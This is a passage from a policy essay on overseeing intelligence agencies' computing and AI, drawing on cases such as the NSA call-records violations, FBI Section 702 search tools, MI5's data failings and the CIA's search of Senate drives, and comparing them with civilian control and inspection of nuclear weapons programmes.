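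The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) asked who in the government had known and raised the possibility of contempt proceedings. The NSA replied that some staff had thought the rule covered only "archived" data. In its *Order* (2009) of 2 March, the court said this explanation "strains credulity", because the NSA itself decided when to archive the data. The NSA also admitted that "no single person" had a complete technical understanding of the system.

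The NSA's repairs had not worked well either. Thirty-one analysts searched the records in April 2008 without realising it, using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. The NSA retrained them and changed the software so that analysts had to switch on access deliberately. One analyst did not install the new version, and two others still searched with 280 unchecked numbers. In February 2009 an engineering review found a second tool that had been making improper searches since 2006.

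The court let the NSA keep collecting the records but barred it from searching them for intelligence without the court's approval in each case, except to prevent an imminent threat to life. By the end of October, analysts were searching again and could share results with trained colleagues, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases.

### Searches that nobody counted

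A similar fault came to light at the FBI in August 2024, when Justice Department overseers found a "filtering" tool that let agents search Section 702 data for an American's messages without anyone counting or tracking the searches, according to the Brennan Center. By law, agents had to record a reason for each such search and get approval.

Reason (2026) describes the tool as a dropdown menu for narrowing a search, but the Justice Department found that choosing a person from the menu started a new search of the raw data. Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reported that the government didn't have enough records to tell whether those searches had followed the rules. The FBI switched the tool off. Its published totals for that period may therefore be too low, which weakens the evidence that searches for Americans' messages fell as steeply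 as the FBI reported.

In its ruling of 17 March 2026, the court extended the programme for another year but reportedly objected to similar tools at other agencies. VPNLab's *Senators* (2026), summarising a report by WIRED, says the tools let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons or records the law requires. Two days later, an official fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gave the FBI's compliance rate as 98.9%. That rate covers searches the FBI had identified and the Justice Department had reviewed, so it can't include searches nobody recorded.

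The ruling is still secret. The public learned of it from a New York Times report in April, according to The American Prospect (2026). In a letter to colleagues, Senator Wyden (2026) wrote that the ruling "describes serious abuses" and that the administration had refused the intelligence committee leaders' request to publish it by 15 May. Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the legal deadline for releasing it passed in September. EPIC has sued for the text. Until it comes out, outsiders can't judge how serious the abuses were or whether the government has a good explanation for the delay.

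None of the public accounts describes these tools as AI. But if an analyst asks a language model to summarise a folder of intercepts and list the Americans mentioned, that request will also be missing from the totals unless the software records it as a search for Americans. The closest British case is GCHQ's faulty method for discovering suspects, which led officers to stop five travellers, though the commissioner didn't say in the published findings whether the method used AI.

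### What MI5 knew and when it told its overseer

MI5 itself reported a fault in one of its computer systems, but several years late. The system, which MI5 set up in 2010, held intercepted and other sensitive data. The law required MI5 to review this data and delete what it no longer needed. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal found in *Liberty and Privacy International v Security Service* (2023) that MI5 had been seriously failing to do this since late 2014.

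The Investigatory Powers Tribunal traced the warnings through MI5's internal papers. One from January 2016 mentioned data in "ungoverned spaces", and an undated one compared much of the system to the "wild west". In December 2016 MI5 told the Home Office that it rated the risk of breaking the law as red, its highest level. The Home Office official then responsible for overseeing MI5 later said they had understood "risk" to mean a possible future failure, not one already happening.

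In October 2018 MI5 told the Home Office that it didn't need to brief the Investigatory Powers Commissioner because the risk had moved from red to amber. That month, its executive board heard that the system was not handling data legally. On 24 January 2019 a committee of the board decided to tell the commissioner. A week later MI5's deputy head wrote to the commissioner that putting the new surveillance law into practice had "helped strengthen our culture of legal compliance". MI5 did not explain the problem until late February.

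The commissioner then acted quickly, sending inspectors in March. In April the commissioner ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully and warned that judges would probably refuse new warrants unless MI5 could show it would handle the material properly. By October the inspectors were satisfied with the new arrangements, although MI5 had only begun to delete the old data.

Privacy International's *Landmark ruling exposes years of rule breaking by MI5* (2023) argues that MI5 "disregarded the law" at its highest levels. The tribunal found no evidence that officers had tried to hide anything, and called the delay "a serious misjudgement". Either way, the commissioner had approved warrants without knowing how MI5 would treat the data.

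### A dispute over the Senate's computers

In 2009 the CIA built a computer network for Senate staff to read millions of documents about its detention and interrogation of prisoners. The staff had their own drives, but the CIA ran the network. In November 2012 Senate staff warned the agency that the network's search tool was indexing their work. The tool ignored access restrictions until April 2013, according to emptywheel's *How CIA Criminalized a Senate Staffer Google Search*.

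In January 2014 CIA officers suspected that Senate staff had obtained an internal review the agency hadn't meant to give them, so they searched the Senate drives. The director, John Brennan, ordered them to stop on 14 January, but the order did not reach everyone in time, and security officers read five of the staff's emails. The CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2014) also found that the two sides had never signed an agreement on who could look at the Senate's part of the network.

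Brennan told the committee about the search and proposed a joint inquiry into how its staff had obtained the documents. The agency also reported the staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes. According to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014), that accusation was based on inaccurate information, five CIA employees had improperly gained or arranged access to the drives, and three of them had not been candid with investigators. Brennan apologised to the committee's leaders. Any overseer who works on an agency's computers, as IPCO's inspectors sometimes do, needs a written agreement on who may monitor that work.

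### Following an expensive building to hidden money

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, had a problem with money rather than software. In 1994 the Senate Intelligence Committee began asking about a $300 million headquarters that the agency was building in Virginia, which local officials had believed was for Rockwell International. The questions revealed that the agency had accumulated unspent money without telling Congress or its supervisors at the Pentagon and the CIA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Agency Reportedly Salted Away $1-Billion Fund* (1995).

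Early estimates ranged from under $1 billion to $1.7 billion. The final figure was $3.7 billion, according to the National Reconnaissance Office's *Management of the National Reconnaissance Program*. Each satellite programme had kept its own secret accounts, and the central office didn't routinely collect them, so even the agency's leaders didn't know the total. The CIA found nothing illegal, and the senior Democrat on the Senate committee said that nobody had lost or misspent the money. But an agency with several billion dollars unknown to its overseers could buy a very large data centre without asking for new funds.

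Congress cut $1.2 billion from the NRO's budget and moved another $820 million to peacekeeping in Bosnia. The director and deputy director lost their jobs. The agency then set up a single accounting system, and according to its own history, other departments copied it. But in 2000 a commission led by two senior members of the intelligence committees recommended a new NRO office that would work in complete secrecy and be exempt from many of the usual funding rules.

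### Trailblazer's whistleblowers and auditors

Around 2000 the NSA began Trailblazer, a programme that used mostly commercial technology to analyse the growing traffic on modern communications networks. Critics inside the agency preferred ThinThread, a smaller system that NSA engineers had developed. In 2002 several former NSA employees and a congressional staff member complained to the Defense Department's hotline for reporting waste and abuse. They alleged that Trailblazer was wasting money and that the NSA had ignored solutions to urgent needs.

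The NSA's own inspector general found "inadequate management and oversight" of contractors in 2003, according to The Vindicator's *Report criticizes project's oversight*. A hotline complaint led to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004). The NSA's director disputed that report's findings, and many of the people the auditors interviewed asked for anonymity because they feared reprisals from management. The NSA abandoned Trailblazer a year or two later, after spending more than $1 billion on it, according to press accounts.

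Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, had helped the auditors. In 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act with keeping secret documents. Most of those charges concerned papers connected with the audit, according to POGO's *Inspector General’s Report Backs NSA Whistleblower’s Allegations of Waste*. The prosecution followed an investigation into leaks to the press, and Drake had also been in touch with a reporter. The case collapsed in 2011, and he pleaded guilty only to a minor computer offence. The public first saw the audit, heavily redacted, in the month of his plea. The Cato Institute had to sue to get a fuller version in 2017.

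### What the Snowden leak added

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Snowden. The first was a secret court order that required the telephone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. The order was part of the programme that the surveillance court had criticised in 2009, but neither the programme nor the criticism had been public. Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, declassified the 2009 papers that September.

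The court had approved the collection and the intelligence committees knew about it, but no overseer was free to publish what the leak revealed. Three months before the leak, Wyden asked Clapper at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans, and Clapper answered "No". After the leak, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examined the programme and found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the programme went beyond what the law allowed, and Congress replaced it.

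Two months after the first stories, Britain's interception commissioner wrote to the agencies to ask how they stored and deleted intercepted material. An inspection of MI5 that November found "illogicality" in its storage and some excessively long retention periods. The inspection took place a year before the failings that the tribunal later condemned.

Snowden also took many documents about spying on foreign governments and other ordinary targets. Disclosing these could help foreign intelligence services without protecting the American public. An overseer required to publish a summary of the court's findings could have revealed the telephone programme with much less harm to intelligence work.

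### What these cases say about faults still hidden

In most of these cases, someone inside the agency knew about the fault, or had enough information to notice it, long before the overseers did. But the known cases can't show what share of faults overseers find, because they leave out the faults that nobody has found. They are also an unreliable guide to how long faults last, since a fault that has been running for ten years and is still hidden isn't among them.

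These cases also do not prove that agencies rarely report their own mistakes, because successful self-reports tend to stay secret while late ones end up in court. Between 2010 and 2013, MI5 found several errors, reported them to its commissioners and took steps that the commissioners accepted. Few outsiders knew about this until the tribunal mentioned it a decade later.

Two overseers could make a rough estimate of the missing faults by examining the same systems independently. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake:

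total faults ≈ (found by the first team × found by the second) ÷ found by both

If one team finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and five are on both lists, the estimated total is 60. Together the teams have found 30 different faults, so about 30 probably remain. The true number is likely to be higher, because both teams will tend to find the obvious faults and miss the well-hidden ones.

### Which remedies worked

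Threatening to stop an agency's work brought the quickest results. MI5 had struggled with its storage for more than four years, but satisfied inspectors within seven months once its warrants were at risk. But a court may be reluctant to carry out such a threat. In 2009 the American judge let the collection continue because the government insisted that it was vital. In 2026 the court approved another year of surveillance despite its objections to the search tools.

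Withholding money worked on the NRO, but it can harm useful programmes as well as correct bad management. Aviation Week's *Depletion of NRO's budget may have gone too far, Kaminski says* reports that the Pentagon's head of procurement thought the cuts might have gone too far. An agency that rents computing power could also lose access that other services depend on if its budget were cut.

Deletion is harder to order after years of poor records. The tribunal refused to cancel MI5's warrants or make it destroy the unlawfully kept data. It reasoned that searching for the data would be nearly impossible and very damaging to national security, and that MI5 had kept only a small proportion of the material too long. The Dutch committee could order deletion more easily because it was dealing with five identifiable datasets. Deleting data also doesn't remove what an AI model has already learned from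 it, so an overseer might have to order the agency to retrain the model or stop using it.

Public reports help only if they come out in time. The 2009 order stayed secret for four and a half years and the Trailblazer audit for more than six. By then Congress had already made decisions that these documents might have informed. The CIA inspector general's full report on the Senate search, *Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014), came out faster. The inspector general finished it in July 2014, and the agency released a redacted version the following January.

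Prosecutors charged Drake and Snowden, but no official in any of these cases faced charges for the fault itself. Often there was no obvious crime, as with the NRO's accounts. In the CIA case the Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation. A Senate aide told PBS this was partly because the computers were on a CIA network that the agency was entitled to monitor.

### How staff can report a fault lawfully

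A 1998 law lets American intelligence employees and contractors report serious faults to an inspector general. The complaint must raise an "urgent concern", which includes a flagrant breach of the law or a serious deficiency in a classified activity, but not a disagreement about policy. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the person who made it can still go to the committees after telling the agency head and following instructions on protecting the secrets.

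A model that regularly misidentifies people would probably qualify. A complaint that the agency chose the wrong model might not. The Trailblazer critics' case had elements of both. Senior officials can also hold up a complaint. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence, on Justice Department advice, withheld it from the committees past the deadline. The committees received it after the dispute became public.

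A presidential directive in 2012 and a law in 2014 banned reprisals, including the loss of a clearance, against intelligence employees who use these channels. Congress extended the protection to contractors in 2018, so it should cover an AI company's engineer who works on an intelligence contract. But employees generally can't take a reprisal claim to court and have to rely on inspectors general, whom the president has shown he is willing to dismiss.

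Lawful channels wouldn't have helped Snowden much with the telephone programme, because they led to committees and officials who already knew about it. They are more useful when the people in charge don't know about a fault.

In Britain, intelligence staff can give secret information to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner without breaching their duty of confidence. If they go to a newspaper instead, they can't defend themselves in court by arguing that the disclosure was in the public interest.

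### Warning signs for an overseer

An agency that can't explain how a whole system works probably can't tell whether the system is legal. The NSA didn't fully understand its telephone database, MI5 didn't know what data its system held, and the NRO couldn't add up its accounts. An inspector can test an agency's understanding by choosing one intercepted message and asking the engineers to trace it through every copy, search tool and model.

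A high compliance rate is not very reassuring unless it is based on a random sample of everything the system does. About 89% of the numbers on the NSA's alert list in January 2009 did not meet the standard. An inspector who picked three at random and asked for the supporting facts would have had a 99.9% chance of finding at least one that fell short. The sample has to come from the system's raw activity, because a list of approved searches will leave out any tool that the agency doesn't consider a form of searching.

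Overseers should also be wary of ordinary words used with special meanings. "Archived", "filter" and "risk" each hid a disagreement about what a system was doing or whether it was already breaking the law. Asking for an example usually clears up the meaning faster than asking for a definition.

Late notification is easier to spot if the overseer can read the agency's internal risk reports. At MI5, the overseer could have exposed the delay by comparing the date when staff first described the problem with the date when the agency reported it. If a rating improves just before a briefing, the overseer should ask what the engineers changed.

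Finally, an agency may announce a repair before anyone has tested it. In January 2009, while examining another of its programmes, the NSA found that a filter meant to block unauthorised collection had not worked since the site opened the previous July.

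## How civilians control nuclear weapons programmes

Nuclear weapons programmes, like classified AI programmes, are large, technical and closed to most legislators, and governments have supervised them for eighty years. The United States put nuclear weapons under civilian control by a public law in 1946, gave Congress an expert committee to oversee them, and later added a safety inspectorate. Even so, it contaminated the land around several of its weapons plants. People designing oversight of an intelligence agency's computers can learn from both the institutions and their failures.

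### A public law for the bomb and a secret memorandum for the NSA

In October 1945 President Truman backed a bill drafted by the War Department that would have kept atomic energy close to the military. He later withdrew his support, and Congress passed a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, had complained that McMahon's bill gave the armed forces too small a role and left finished weapons in civilian hands, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

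The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* set up an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The commission owned all the fissile material in the country, meaning the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and nearly every plant that could make it. The president had to decide at least once a year how much fissile material to produce, and expressly consent each year to building weapons. A committee of officers advised on military matters and could appeal to the president through the service secretaries. The commission reported to Congress every January and July.

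The same law created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", the same phrase that now defines the president's duty to inform the intelligence committees.

Truman created the NSA very differently, by a memorandum of 24 October 1952 to the Secretaries of State and Defense, which the agency reproduces in NSA's *Truman Memorandum*. The journalist James Bamford, in an account hosted by EFF, describes it as a seven-page top secret text. The agency came into being eleven days later with ten thousand employees, without debate in Congress or an announcement to the press. The official manual of government bodies omitted it until 1957, and its head first testified publicly to Congress in 1975, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Secret Truman Order Creates National Security Agency*.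 In the 1970s a plaintiff sued for the memorandum and a federal court let the government keep it secret, as Judge Neaher noted when the same plaintiff sued again.

Truman called code-breaking a national responsibility and not a purely military one, according to *The Brownell Committee and the Establishment of NSA, 4 November 1952*. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* adds that the new arrangement removed the Joint Chiefs of Staff from the chain of command. The Secretary of Defense took charge, under a committee that included the Secretary of State.

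Civilians had final authority over both the nuclear weapons programme and the NSA. But anyone could read the atomic commission's rules, and a committee of Congress had a legal right to know what the commission was doing. The NSA had no public charter, and the few senior members of Congress who oversaw it in its early years asked few questions. A 1959 law about the agency dealt mainly with its staff and let it keep their names and number secret. A 1992 law and a public presidential order now describe the NSA's functions, but neither limits how much computing power it may have.

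Public law covers nuclear weapons more fully than the NSA's powers over computing, partly because nobody could have hidden the bomb after Hiroshima, whereas a code-breaking agency works best when its targets haven't heard of it. The NSA is now well known, so this is no longer much of a reason to leave those powers out of public law.

### Who builds the weapons and who may use them

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, now does the weapons work once done by the Atomic Energy Commission. Its laboratories design the warheads and its factories make and maintain them. The armed forces say what they need and put the weapons on missiles, bombers and submarines. At first the commission also kept the finished bombs, but presidents began transferring them to the armed forces in 1951, and by the late 1960s the armed forces held them all.

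This split between builder and user supports a useful yearly check. The directors of the three weapons laboratories each assess whether the warheads are still safe and reliable, after a team that includes experts from other laboratories has challenged the findings. The Secretaries of Energy and Defense may add comments but must pass the reports to the president unaltered, and the president sends them to Congress, so an engineer's doubts can reach Congress without an official softening them. The directors have an interest in the result because their laboratories designed the weapons. Still, no law provides for a similar check on intelligence AI, and the NSA does much of its own testing.

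The 1946 Act also defined a class of secrets by subject. "Restricted data" covered everything about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power, unless the commission decided that publication would do no harm. Unlike ordinary government secrets, which an official must decide to classify, restricted data are secret from the start, even if a private researcher works them out at home. Lawyers call them "born secret". The Act allowed the death penalty for passing them on with intent to injure the United States. The civilian commission decided what to release, so the armed forces could not make that decision alone.

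The US president has authority over the use of nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 lets the president direct the Atomic Energy Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. People often cite the Act as the only formal statutory basis for presidential control, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb. Officers who receive a launch order check that it is authentic, but no law requires anyone else to agree with it. Many weapons also have electronic locks, so the crew holding one can't use it without a code from higher command. These controls stop a general from starting a nuclear war on his own authority, but they don't restrain the president.

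### An expert committee that became an ally

The joint committee had stronger powers than today's intelligence committees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, it handled all atomic legislation for both chambers and saw data that other committees could not. It had about 20 staff, when most committees could have only four professionals and six clerks, and it could borrow experts from the departments it oversaw. From 1954 the Defense Department also had to keep it informed. Before the Atomic Energy Commission could share restricted data with another country, the proposal had to be before the committee for 30 days, which gave Congress time to block it.

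Above all, the committee insisted on hearing about decisions before they were made. An intelligence committee that did the same would discuss a chip purchase before the agency signed the contract.

The committee's privileged access left the rest of Congress ignorant. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where they were, and found out only after joining the joint committee in 1971. He was also shocked by how close the joint committee's staff were to the commission and to the navy officers who wanted nuclear submarines. Craig Hosmer, a member of the joint committee, had complained in 1960 that nobody quite knew which policies the committee decided and which the commission did.

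Nearly all the members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted more nuclear technology, and one observer credited them with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. That shared purpose helped make the committee effective but also made it a poor judge of the programme's safety. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Congress abolished the committee the next year.

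In 2004 the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 suggested the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as a model for overseeing intelligence, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The joint committee's veto could not return in its old form, because the Supreme Court struck down such vetoes in 1983. Staff numbers are not the main problem now, since each intelligence committee has more staff than the joint committee had. The joint committee's legal right to information did not ensure that it was fully informed. In the 1950s Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, withheld some information from it on the ground that he was also the president's confidential adviser.

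### How the commission policed itself

The Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power and also judged whether reactors were safe. Critics saw this as an obvious conflict of interest, and in 1974 Congress broke the commission up. Three House Democrats recalled in a letter, reported in the American Nuclear Society's *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE* (2025), that this was partly meant to increase public confidence in the industry's safety. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the regulation of civilian reactors. The weapons plants went to a separate research agency and then, in 1977, to the Department of Energy, which both ran them and set their safety rules. Congress had therefore left the same conflict of interest in the weapons plants, which were hidden from public view.

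In December 1949 the Hanford plant in Washington state released radioactive iodine to help the Air Force learn how to detect Soviet plutonium production. People living nearby found out in 1986. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) says that the government shielded the plants from independent oversight during the Cold War to maximise production, and that workers, neighbours and the environment suffered serious harm. The joint committee was entitled to full information for three decades of that period.

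Rocky Flats, near Denver, made the plutonium cores of American warheads. After a fire there in 1969, Edward Martell, a chemist who didn't work for the plant, found plutonium in the soil outside it. In 1987 James Stone, an engineer who had lost his job at Rocky Flats, told the FBI about environmental crimes by the contractor, Rockwell International. On 6 June 1989 about 75 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency got into the plant by arranging a meeting about a supposed threat from saboteurs, and then searched it.

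Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental offences, including storing hazardous waste in leaking containers, and paid $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged no individuals, which angered some of the grand jurors. The plant had stopped making cores in late 1989 and never resumed.

The raid on Rocky Flats was possible because ordinary environmental law applied to nuclear weapons plants. The Energy Department had argued that its plants were exempt from hazardous waste law, but a federal court rejected that argument in 1984 in a case about a plant in Tennessee. The agents who searched Rocky Flats had their own legal powers and no responsibility for producing warheads.

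Such a raid on an intelligence agency's data centre is harder to imagine. Contamination from a nuclear site spreads beyond the fence, where a chemist with no clearance can measure it. Someone whom a model has wrongly marked as suspicious has no comparable physical evidence. Outsiders may still learn something about a data centre's capacity through ordinary law, since large data centres usually need air-pollution permits for their diesel generators.

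### A safety board without members or full access

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in September 1988, nine months before the raid. In an Energy Department presentation, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, Sosson (2026) attributes this to growing concern about how well the department was protecting workers and the public. According to DNFSB, the law requires the board to consist of five civilian experts on nuclear safety, with no more than three from one party. The board analyses, advises and recommends, but the Secretary of Energy remains both "operator and regulator" of the plants and can reject its recommendations, as happened with its advice on a tritium plant in South Carolina.

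The board has been short of members since January 2025, when it fell to two. One left that October at the end of a term, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member, Shetty reported in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (2025). GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) notes that a recent law stops most members from staying on until a successor arrives. The board loses its power to make formal recommendations after a year without a quorum of three, according to The Spokesman-Review, so that power has presumably lapsed. The technical staff still carry out reviews, and the departing chairman delegated authority to demand reports from the department, Exchange Monitor reported.

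The board has since had trouble getting access too. In July 2025 DNFSB (2025) told Congress that the department had refused it nothing in the previous six months. A year later DNFSB (2026) listed eight explicit refusals in six months and called its access problems the most significant in its history. Its staff could no longer join a regular safety call between NNSA and its sites, and some reports they received from the Nevada site now had passages blacked out. They could not finish reviewing the electrical testers that the Pantex plant in Texas uses on nuclear explosives, where a stray current could be dangerous. In November the board still lacked full access in Nevada, according to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026).

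The law entitles the board to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the board itself considers necessary. In a letter to the Energy Secretary in April, the board argued that the Secretary may turn away only a person who lacks the right clearance or doesn't need the information for their duties (DNFSB 2026). It also rejected some officials' suggestion that the department needn't answer a board without a quorum. The board's reading fits the words of the law better than the department's, though the department has a case. The board's authority covers only defence nuclear facilities, and some of the meetings and reports also concern other buildings. Officials may also speak more freely about unfinished plans when no inspector is listening.

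Other checks on the weapons complex have also weakened. Staff cuts have reduced federal oversight of how securely the sites keep nuclear material, as Newhouse reported in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (2026). The Arms Control Association suspects that a new departmental programme, Project Velocity, is meant to weaken safety rules while production increases.

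A right of access that is strong on paper can evidently disappear within a year. Outsiders know this because the board must tell Congress twice a year about every refusal, and its letters are public. Few intelligence overseers have such a duty. If Canada's NSIRA or an American inspector general had to publish the number of requests an agency refused, with the details in a secret annex, a minister or committee would notice a change in access much sooner.

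### Britain licenses its weapons factories

A civil regulator has power over the sites where Britain makes its nuclear warheads. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which also licenses nuclear power stations, licenses the Atomic Weapons Establishment's sites at Aldermaston and Burghfield. They have needed licences since 1997. Inspectors can enter the sites, order improvements and stop unsafe work, and the regulator also prosecutes. In 2018 a court fined the operator £1 million after an electrical accident that nearly injured a worker.

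The regulator can do this without reviewing the warhead's design, which it leaves to the Ministry of Defence and the ministry's own safety regulator. It asks whether the building would survive a fire and whether workers are safe. An inspector of an agency's data centre could similarly check the number of machines, the logs and the error rates without learning which ciphers the agency can break. This separation would be harder to maintain for AI, because an inspector may need to read real intercepts to judge whether a model has translated them correctly.

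### Publishing the size of the arsenal

For decades the size of the American nuclear stockpile was secret. In 2010 the government announced that it had 5,113 warheads, down from a peak of 31,255 in 1967. The first Trump administration published one more figure and then stopped. The Biden administration resumed publication in 2021, and in July 2024 it gave a total of 3,748 as of September 2023. No later official total seems to have appeared. The Energy and Defense departments must agree before either can release one. Britain has disclosed less since 2021, when it raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads and said it would no longer publish the number in service.

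The years in which the United States disclosed the size of its nuclear stockpile did no obvious damage. Knowing that the country has 3,748 warheads doesn't help an enemy defend against them. Knowing how many commercial AI chips an agency has wouldn't help an enemy defend itself either, but knowing how many custom code-breaking machines it has would. An agency could publish its total of commercial chips a few years late and share the count of code-breaking machines only with cleared overseers.

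Counting plutonium is harder than counting warheads. In 1996 the Energy Department reported that the United States had made or acquired 111.4 tonnes since the 1940s, and that its records differed from its measurements by 2.8 tonnes. International inspectors assume that 8 kilograms is enough for a bomb, so the difference would be enough for about 350 bombs. The department blamed crude early measurements and material stuck in pipes, and there is no evidence that anyone stole it. The same percentage error on 115,000 AI chips would be about 2,900 chips. An agency couldn't explain that gap in the same way, because chips have serial numbers and can be counted individually.

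### Nuclear weapons and intelligence compute side by side

| Feature | American nuclear weapons | American intelligence compute |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory charter | Public law since 1946 | Secret memorandum in 1952; public laws since, none limiting compute |
| Separation of builder and user | Energy Department builds, armed forces deploy | Companies supply most chips and many models; agencies adapt, run and use them |
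| Safety inspectorate | Advisory board, with one of five seats filled at last report | None for compute; inspectors general may examine it |
| Published quantities | Warhead totals for some years; past totals for fissile material | Overall budgets only |
| Legislative expertise | Specialist joint committee until 1977; now several committees | Two intelligence committees with no published count of engineers |
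| Ease of counting | Warheads easy to count, bulk material difficult | Chips easy at a known site, difficult across rented and shared sites |

### Where the comparison fails

Fissile material is rare because making it takes reactors or enrichment plants, which few governments have and even fewer can hide. In 1946 the American government already owned almost all of the country's supply, so Congress could make ownership a state monopoly without taking much from private owners. AI chips are ordinary commercial goods. Nvidia sells millions of them a year, and the 115,000 or so that the agencies might buy for $9 billion would be a few per cent of that. Companies own most of the world's stock and rent some of it to the agencies. A law that made every AI chip government property would therefore confiscate the whole industry's chips to oversee the small share that agencies use.

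Congress ended the government's nuclear monopoly to allow commercial use. It let companies build reactors in 1954 and own the fuel in 1964, eighteen years after the monopoly began, and replaced government ownership with licences and accounting. AI computing began in private hands, so the licensing system is a better comparison than the monopoly. Very few factories can make the most advanced chips, which makes them a bottleneck like enrichment plants. A government could track deliveries from these factories, although the records wouldn't show what customers later do with the chips.

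An annual count of chips is also a weaker guide to an agency's capabilities than an annual count of warheads is to an air force's. A warhead is only a weapon, while a chip can do many different jobs, and better software can make it far more useful. Chips will be out of date in several years, whereas the plutonium in warheads has a half-life of about 24,000 years.

Oversight also has a different purpose. Civilian control of nuclear weapons exists largely to prevent their use in war, and no country has used one in war since 1945. Intelligence agencies use their computers all day, and most of the harm would come from routine use. A president can personally authorise every nuclear strike but could not approve each message if a system handled a billion a day.

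### Which institutions would transfer

Of the nuclear controls, a public charter would be the easiest to apply to intelligence computing. Congress could state what the computing is for, who must approve its growth and what the committees must be told, without naming any targets. It could also copy the yearly decision on nuclear weapons production by having the president approve each agency's total compute every year, with the figure in a secret annex. An agency would need fresh approval to exceed that figure. The committees would then see increases in scale, which the Senate's proposed reports on new uses of AI would not show them.

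The laboratories' yearly assessment would also work well for intelligence agencies' AI. Cleared testers from outside an agency would examine its most important models, a second team would try to prove the testers wrong, and the agency's head would have to forward both reports unaltered. Some of the Energy Department's laboratories already have the secure computers and cleared scientists. But the laboratories also work for intelligence agencies, so Congress would need to check who pays the testers.

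A safety board for classified AI programmes would need different experts and stronger powers. Engineers who understand fires and radiation can't tell whether a translation model works. Britain's licences are a better starting point than the American board, because a regulator that can stop work doesn't depend on the goodwill of the department it inspects. An agency would object, with some reason, that stopping a system during a crisis could cost lives. The law could let the head of government overrule the inspector in writing, with a copy to the legislature.

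The rule that information is born secret shouldn't be extended to AI. University and company researchers publish AI discoveries every day that an agency might also have made, and a law making all such knowledge secret would be unworkable and oppressive. The government struggled to enforce the rule even for the hydrogen bomb. In 1979 it went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the weapon worked, and gave up after similar material appeared elsewhere.

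### Civilian control was never neutral

The civilians who controlled the American bomb were not impartial. The commission built the weapons it was supposed to control, the joint committee pressed it to build more, and the safety board advises a department that can ignore its advice. All of them were Americans with security clearances who wanted the arsenal to work. Civilian control determined which Americans made the decisions, but it gave the Soviet Union no reason to believe what they said about the size of the arsenal. Rival governments accepted such figures only when they could check them with satellites and, later, their own inspectors.

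Defenders of civilian control can fairly reply that it was never meant to be neutral. An elected government should decide how to defend the country, and a commission of outsiders with no stake in the result might have decided badly. The record supports the defenders on the use of weapons, since no officer has ever fired one without authority, but it supports the critics on safety, where the overseers' enthusiasm for the programme did lasting damage. Oversight of intelligence computing faces the same danger, because a committee that mostly hears what AI can do for the agencies may be slow to ask about its errors.

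The 1946 Act left room for neutral oversight. It barred the commission from sharing information about industrial uses with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also provided that any part of the Act that conflicted with a later international agreement approved by the Senate or Congress would cease to have effect. Congress thus agreed in advance to set aside its secrecy rules if a reliable method of international inspection was found. A law on intelligence agencies' computing power could contain the same clause.

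## How neutral inspectors check secret military sites

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have checked nuclear sites for more than sixty years, and in 1988 American and Soviet officers began inspecting each other's missile bases. Governments kept large areas closed to both groups. Negotiators usually agreed in advance how inspectors at a secret site could confirm one fact, such as the number of warheads on a missile, while the host covered everything else.

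### What the nuclear inspectors don't see

IAEA safeguards consist of accounting for nuclear material and inspecting the places that hold it, so that a government can't turn it into weapons unnoticed. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have no such duty, but have made "voluntary offers". Each lists the facilities the IAEA may check, and all others are off limits (Mayhew, *Verification Is Possible*, 2021). Even at the listed facilities, inspections depend on whether the IAEA has money to spare (Shea, *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, 2001). No international inspector checks the warhead plants at Pantex or Aldermaston.

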